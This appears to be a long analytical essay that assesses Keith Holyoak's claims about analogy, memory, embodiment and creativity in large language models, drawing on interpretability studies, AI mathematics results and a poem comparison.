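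Attention has two links to human analogy. It constantly computes similarities, and comparing is also central to mapping. It also keeps keys and values separate, so the network can use one thing to find another. This separation resembles *variable binding*, in which a role such as "attacker" has a different filler in each story, the general in one and the doctor in another. Holyoak had worked on this problem long before, and in 2003 he and John Hummel published a neural network model that bound roles to fillers by making them active at the same time.

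Webb and colleagues allowed that a large network might instead process all the relations at once. It could then reach the same answer without any equivalent of the human steps.

### Symbols inside a language model

The clearest evidence for something like variable binding comes from Webb's later work, in which Holyoak was not involved. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies Llama 3 70B, a model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. The researchers gave the model two sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the same rule, either ABA or ABB, and a third to complete. With words as tokens, an ABA problem might be "lamp river lamp, seven coat seven, green door", with the answer "green". The model got 95% right.

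Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that do this in stages:

1. Heads in the early layers mark each token by its role. In "lamp river lamp" the last word repeats the first, so it counts as an A.
2. Heads in the middle layers predict the next role from the earlier examples, which here is A again.
3. Heads in the later layers find the token that has this role in the current sequence, "green".

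To test whether these heads cause the answer, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles. They copied the heads' activity from one prompt into the other, which pushed the model towards the answer that the copied role implied. When they disabled the heads, the probability of a right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost none were left.

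Yang and colleagues consider this strikingly at odds with the idea of LLMs as engines of approximate retrieval, and for this task they are right. But the task is very simple. It involves one relation, sameness, whereas matching the general to the doctor requires several relations to fit together. The roles were also not perfectly abstract, since the heads' output kept some information about the particular tokens. People's reasoning also depends on content to some extent, so Yang and colleagues suggest that the brain may use a similarly approximate method.

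In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) then asked where such mechanisms come from. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. They replaced a network's internal signal for one role with the signal for the other and counted how often the answer switched to what the opposite rule would give. A high rate means the network uses an abstract role.

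Neither link was necessary. The rate was 100% in a transformer whose queries, keys and values were the same, and about 90% in one that did not compare similarities in the usual way. A plain network with no attention also reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to train. Varied training data mattered much more. The rate was close to zero with 200 training examples and reached 100% with 100,000.

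In one experiment, Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each token only ever appeared in one role, so a network could learn which tokens were As instead of learning the rule. These networks solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but when the vocabulary was small, the networks failed if the researchers reversed the roles. The altered problems revealed a shortcut that the ordinary ones had not, which supports the critics' method of altering problems to test for mimicry. The result also supports Holyoak's suggestion that the size and variety of the training text may have pushed LLMs towards abstract relations, although the networks were small and reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama.

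*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar order of events in another artificial task. Transformers memorised first and later learned to solve analogies, as their internal representations of the two sets of relations aligned. Whether they learned to solve analogies depended heavily on the training conditions.

### Relations between words and stories

Evidence on richer relations is more mixed. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found attention heads that represent a relation such as "antonym" in the same way whether the question is open-ended or multiple choice. They found no such representation for "previous" and "next", the relations most shuffled-alphabet problems depend on. This suggests another reason models may fail on these problems, which is that they can handle "next" well in the ordinary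 alphabet without having a general concept of it that carries over to a new one.

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ___". They used only analogies where the model could recall both facts and could not get the answer from the second half alone. When a model answered correctly, its middle and upper layers usually contained the relation (here, "author of"). When it answered incorrectly, those layers usually still contained facts about the book and the author, but the relation was much more often missing.

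Some failures had a different cause. Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in failed problems with a pair from a problem the model had solved, which corrected at most 38% of them. In up to 38% of the remaining cases, they could correct the answer by copying the model's internal activity for "Jane Austen" to the word "as". The model had encoded the relation but had not carried it to the word where it was needed. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who have difficulty finding the relation but apply it fairly easily, citing a 2017 study by Kubricht, Lu and Holyoak.

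With stories, they found something closer to human mapping. They compared the model's internal representations of the words in two stories and counted the pairs in which each word was the other's closest match. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When the model picked the right analogy, the two analogous stories had more of these pairs than the source and a story that merely shared its vocabulary. When it picked wrongly, this difference mostly disappeared.

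This finding comes closest so far to evidence of mapping inside an LLM, but it is a correlation. Lee and colleagues did not disturb the matched pairs to see whether the answer changed, as Yang and colleagues did with attention heads. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) repeat a standard warning that a model may not use the information researchers can extract from it. They had little success extracting story analogies from small Llama 3 models. Their method scored about 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, for ranking analogous stories above others, and prompting the Llama models directly worked no better. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when prompted, but these are closed models, so outside researchers cannot examine their internals in the same way.

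## Learning, memory, physical experience and creativity

Even if researchers found human-style mapping inside an LLM, Holyoak would still see large differences between it and a person. An LLM learns differently, lacks a person's memory and physical experience, and in his view creates nothing on its own initiative. Some of these differences were limitations of GPT-3 that developers have since reduced, but he expects others to last.

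### Learning from human text

GPT-3 needed too much text to be a model of how children learn to reason, "at least if we consider linguistic inputs alone", as Webb and colleagues put it, since a child also takes in years of sights, sounds and touch. Children need no special training to think by analogy. Holyoak told The MIT Press Reader that they begin at about three and do it well by five or six, before any school teaches it.

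Holyoak also argues that an LLM may pick up a sensitivity to analogy from human text, but people evolved the ability to think by analogy without any such text to learn from, and there is no reason to suppose that an LLM would do the same. This is why Webb and colleagues call the models' ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence".

Saying that language models borrowed their ability to reason is only a claim about where the ability came from. If reasoning is defined by its function, as Holyoak defines it, a borrowed ability to reason is still an ability to reason. Individual people also borrow, since a child learns language and many ready-made analogies from adults. The contrast is therefore between language models and the human species as a whole, which had nobody to borrow from.

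Li and Webb's small networks complicate the argument a little, because they learned abstract roles from artificial sequences and never saw human prose. But the only relation they learned was sameness, which the researchers had built into the sequences, so the result falls well short of showing a spontaneous disposition to think by analogy.

Training has also changed. With its o1 model in September 2024, OpenAI made reinforcement learning a much larger part of how its models learn to reason. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, such as a correct answer, so the model can find methods that nobody wrote down. It still starts from human text, so Holyoak's point still holds, but its reasoning ability no longer comes entirely from predicting what people wrote.

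### Memory

People can search their episodic memory, their memories of particular past events, for something that resembles the problem they are trying to solve. GPT-3 could not, because it had only its parameters, which no conversation changed, and a context window of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. It solved the radiation problem while the general's story was in that window, but once the window was empty, it went back to proposing a radioactive source inside the tumour. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had "learned nothing from processing the analogy". A person who compares several such cases may also form a new general concept, but GPT-3 had no way to keep one.

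This claim about GPT-3 does not hold in the same form for current products. OpenAI announced in February 2024 that ChatGPT could carry saved details between conversations, and in April 2025 that it could draw on all of a user's past chats. A saved note about the general's story could therefore help ChatGPT with the tumour problem a month later. The conversation still does not change the model's parameters, so this is closer to consulting notes than to learning from experience.

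Stored memory helps only if the system retrieves the right entry. A search for text similar to a question about a tumour tends to return other medical conversations before an analogous story about a fortress. People have much the same weakness. McGovern and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark of story analogies on which LLMs did well when the surface details pointed to the right story and struggled when they did not. Storing a distant source therefore makes it available, but the system still has the harder task of recognising that it is relevant.

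### The gumball problem

Holyoak and his students once gave children a practical version of the radiation experiment. Each child first heard a story about a genie who moved his jewels between two bottles by rolling his magic carpet into a tube. The child then had to move some balls from one bowl to another that was out of reach, using whatever was provided, including a large sheet of paper. The analogous solution was to roll the paper into a tube and send the balls through it. Holyoak told The MIT Press Reader that one four-year-old thought of this without a hint, and that children aged 10 to 12 almost always found the solution, at least after a hint.

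Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same story and a description of the objects. It mostly proposed elaborate devices with many unnecessary steps and no clear way for the gumballs to get across. Yet when they asked it to explain the analogy, it matched all the main parts of the story to the problem. They concluded that it could map the story onto the problem but did not understand the physical world well enough to use that mapping. They also noted that the children had real objects in front of them, which probably helped.

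In this explanation, as in the later one about counting, a model failed because it lacked a skill other than analogy. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. GPT-4's scores rose when the team supplied the missing counting skill, but nobody tested whether GPT-3 would suggest rolling up the paper if given the missing physical knowledge.

Holyoak now rightly limits the point about perception to "early LLMs". In March 2023 Google researchers introduced PaLM-E, a language model that also takes in camera images and can plan a robot's actions, such as fetching a bag of crisps from a drawer. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini 2.0 model that controls a robot's movements directly. In the company's demonstrations, robots running it folded origami and packed snacks into bags.

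So GPT-3 lacked contact with the physical world, but not all LLMs do. The systems that have such contact show that a model can control a body, but not that it can use an analogy to invent a tool. If a current model solved the gumball problem, that wouldn't be strong evidence either, because the problem has been in print for decades. A fair test would need a new story and new objects.

### Imitation and the 2024 lecture

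In his 2025 essay, Holyoak calls LLMs "imitation machines" because developers train them first to predict the most probable continuation of what people have written, and then to give users the answer they are looking for. Both aims favour the expected answer, and he thinks the combination is an excellent recipe for "snuffing out any spark of serious creativity", whereas a human apprentice may eventually surpass the teacher.

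This explains well why so much AI writing is bland. It is a weaker argument about what the models can do at their best, because the most probable continuation of a hard problem may be a correct solution that nobody has found yet. Training that rewards correct answers also has a different effect from training that rewards familiar ones.

A harsher remark comes from a public lecture Holyoak gave at UCLA in October 2024. Alam (2024), in *UCLA's 137th Faculty Research Lecture discusses current state of AI*, quotes him as saying of AI that "all it's doing is regurgitating all this information you gave it". Holyoak may have been describing other scholars' position, since Alam introduces the quotation with what he said "many scholars agree" on. If it was his own view, it would contradict his experiments. Four months after the lecture, Holyoak wrote that AI had "clearly passed the bar" for creativity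 if that only means making something novel and valuable. The quotation is too ambiguous to set against his published work.

His complaint about poetry in the same lecture is clearly his own. He read out Sylvia Plath's poem "Metaphors" and then a poem with a similar meaning that he had asked ChatGPT to write. ChatGPT's poem reused some of Plath's phrases, and he called it "nauseatingly cliche". He concluded that ChatGPT "can interpret but can't create", which fits his finding that GPT-4 was good at explaining other people's metaphors.

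### The analogical spark

In *Analogy and the Generation of Ideas*, Holyoak, Ichien and Lu (2023) describe an autonomous creator as one with an internal motivation to create, who can choose goals, materials and methods and judge the results. They treat this as a matter of degree, so an agent that lacks one of these features is less creative rather than uncreative. They also single out distant analogies as a source of new ideas. For example, Alexander Graham Bell drew on the structure of the human ear when inventing the telephone.

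In the 2025 essay, Holyoak says that AI does not choose its own problems and usually cannot tell which of its discoveries are interesting. He adds that no AI has yet produced "the initial analogical spark", which is noticing, without being asked, that a known situation might help explain a new one in a way that advances knowledge.

Choosing a problem and noticing an analogy are separate abilities. Gick and Holyoak chose the radiation problem for their students, but the few who solved it without a hint may have noticed the analogy themselves. The spark therefore requires only that the solver notice the analogy without being pointed to the source.

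In most research on LLMs and analogy, researchers point the model to the source analog, or at least tell it to look for one. McGovern and colleagues describe analogical prompting, in which the user asks the model to produce a relevant example before it attempts the problem. This worked better than standard ways of prompting a model to reason step by step, especially with larger models. The model finds its own source, unlike GPT-3 with the general's story, but only because the user tells it to look for one.

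*Serendipity by Design* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and LLMs did not have to notice a useful comparison themselves. They had to invent features for everyday products, such as a backpack, by borrowing a property from something assigned at random, such as an octopus. This reliably helped people. If random comparisons can help, a machine might make up for a lack of insight by trying thousands of them and keeping the few that work. Holyoak would presumably not call that a creative spark, but the resulting idea could be just as useful.

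### New mathematics by AI

Holyoak published his claim about the spark in February 2025, and AI has since produced a lot of new mathematics. An early example came from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its language models repeatedly propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The earlier method, derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, needs 49.

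This result is hard to reconcile with the "can only imitate" claim, because there was no existing solution to copy. If imitation includes applying known methods to new problems, then most human mathematicians are imitators too. People are also less necessary as judges than Holyoak suggested, because a program can check many such results automatically.

His point about choosing problems holds up better. People decided that the matrix problem was worth solving and wrote the test for scoring the answers. Solving a famous open problem does not show that a model could have recognised an important question nobody had asked.

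It is harder to say whether the models noticed analogies. When a prompt states a problem without suggesting a method, the model has to find any useful comparison itself. If it then borrowed a technique from a distant part of mathematics, it did what most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do. The model's working would be better evidence of this than a finished proof, since proofs seldom record how anyone thought of them. Still, mathematicians often borrow methods from other fields, and it would be surprising if so many new results had involved no such borrowing. Holyoak's claim was reasonable when he made it, but it is probably out of date.

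### One poem against another

Holyoak's main evidence on artistic creativity is his own case study, which appeared online in November 2025. In it, he compares "The Sifter", a poem he wrote that year, with one by GPT-5.

The idea came to Holyoak during the last episode of the television series *The Leopard*, when a dying prince says that he must search the ashes of his mistakes for a few specks of happiness. Holyoak was 75, and his family's house had burned down earlier that year. He had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins for valuables. Within a couple of minutes of the prince's speech, he had decided to write about old age as sifting through the remains of one's memory. This is a clear example of what he means by a spark, because nobody asked him for a comparison and he found it in his memory of a particular event.

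Holyoak took three and a half months to finish the poem. He could not reconcile rhymed, regular verse with scattered memories until he saw sea grass swaying off a Swedish island, which reminded him of the classical Chinese poetry he had translated. He then alternated two formal stanzas with two bare fragments, one about the sea grass and one about his newborn son's first look at him.

The next day he gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for a poem of the same length, 18 lines. GPT-5 wrote it in less than half a minute. The poem was in rhymed couplets, such as "Mistakes, like ashes, drift away, / Yet golden specks of joy will stay." Holyoak thought it was a remarkable technical achievement with no literary merit.

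He showed both poems, unlabelled, to two expert readers and asked which one a machine had written. The senior reader was a poet, editor and critic, and the junior reader was an award-winning Youth Poet Laureate. Both answered correctly. The junior reader found GPT-5's poem "pretty unoriginal and bland", and the senior reader called it something like "a closed system of platitudes".

Two people guessing at random would both be right a quarter of the time, so the score is weak evidence. The readers' reasons are more informative, but they concern only one pair of poems. Holyoak wrote one of the poems, chose the occasion, wrote the prompt and interpreted the outcome. One of the readers, Koon Woon, already knew some of Holyoak's poetry from the earlier test of GPT-4, so he may have recognised the style. GPT-5 had a single attempt, with no chance to revise. Holyoak accepts that better prompts or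 further training would improve the results, and that a person could easily have written the machine's poem. He also cites research in which non-experts preferred AI poems and often took them for human ones.

The comparison does not test his central claim, which is about authenticity. If both readers had guessed wrong, he would still have called GPT-5's poem inauthentic, because he thinks a poem's authenticity, like a footprint's, depends on what made it. The most useful part of the study is his account of how he wrote his own poem. It relies on introspection, which psychologists distrust, but he made notes as soon as he had finished and could link many of the steps to outside events. The account describes in detail what he thinks the machine lacks, but it does not show that a good poem requires it.

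### Emotion, consciousness and the self

Holyoak thinks the main thing AI lacks is inner experience. In the case study he quotes his 2024 paper *Why I Am Not a Turing Machine*, where he wrote that AI will never communicate emotions through art "because it has no emotions to communicate", nor express an authentic self "because it has no self". He makes the same point in the essay he adapted from *The Human Edge* (2025), where he traces human creativity to a wandering mind guided by what remains of one person's lifetime of experiences and feelings. A model has no such life to draw on, and he thinks this may be an insurmountable limit in art.

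Holyoak sees this as an old dispute. In 1949 the neuroscientist Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either. In practice we judge other people by what they say and do, and Turing proposed judging machines the same way. Holyoak accepts this approach for reasoning but rejects it for feeling.

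Holyoak argues for the difference in the extract from his 2019 book, *Can AI Write Authentic Poetry?* If consciousness were defined by a function such as self-regulation, a thermostat would be slightly conscious, which he considers absurd. He finds the main alternatives absurd too. If consciousness were brain activity, a surgeon should be able to open a skull and see it, and if it were something non-physical, it is hard to understand how it could move a poet's hand. He called himself "officially agnostic" about the nature of consciousness, but concluded that AI has no apparent path to it and that inner experience cannot be defined as a computational process.

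A functionalist would answer that the thermostat rules out only a very crude definition, and that consciousness may require a much richer organisation, like the brain's. The philosopher David Chalmers argued for a version of this idea in 1995 by imagining a person's neurons being replaced one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, and it is hard to name a point at which the experience would fade. Holyoak conceded something similar in his 2024 lecture. According to Alam, he said that an artificial neuron can model a physical one, and that it then "doesn't matter" whether it is made of flesh and blood or silicon. He also said that the brain has many properties that no algorithm can capture, so he needs to explain which ones and why.

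*Will AI Succeed?* puts the burden of proof on people who take Holyoak's side. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. No such argument has won general acceptance. This is a fair objection to his "never", but the lack of proof that machines cannot be conscious is not evidence that any of them are. Chalmers's argument also gives little support to the claim that LLMs are conscious, because a network trained to predict text is not a part-by-part copy of a brain.

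Holyoak's case is stronger for present systems. When a person describes grief, we usually take the description as evidence of grief. An LLM learned to produce such descriptions from the writing of people who had felt grief, and would probably produce them whether or not it felt anything. Its words are therefore much weaker evidence of an inner life than the same words from a person.
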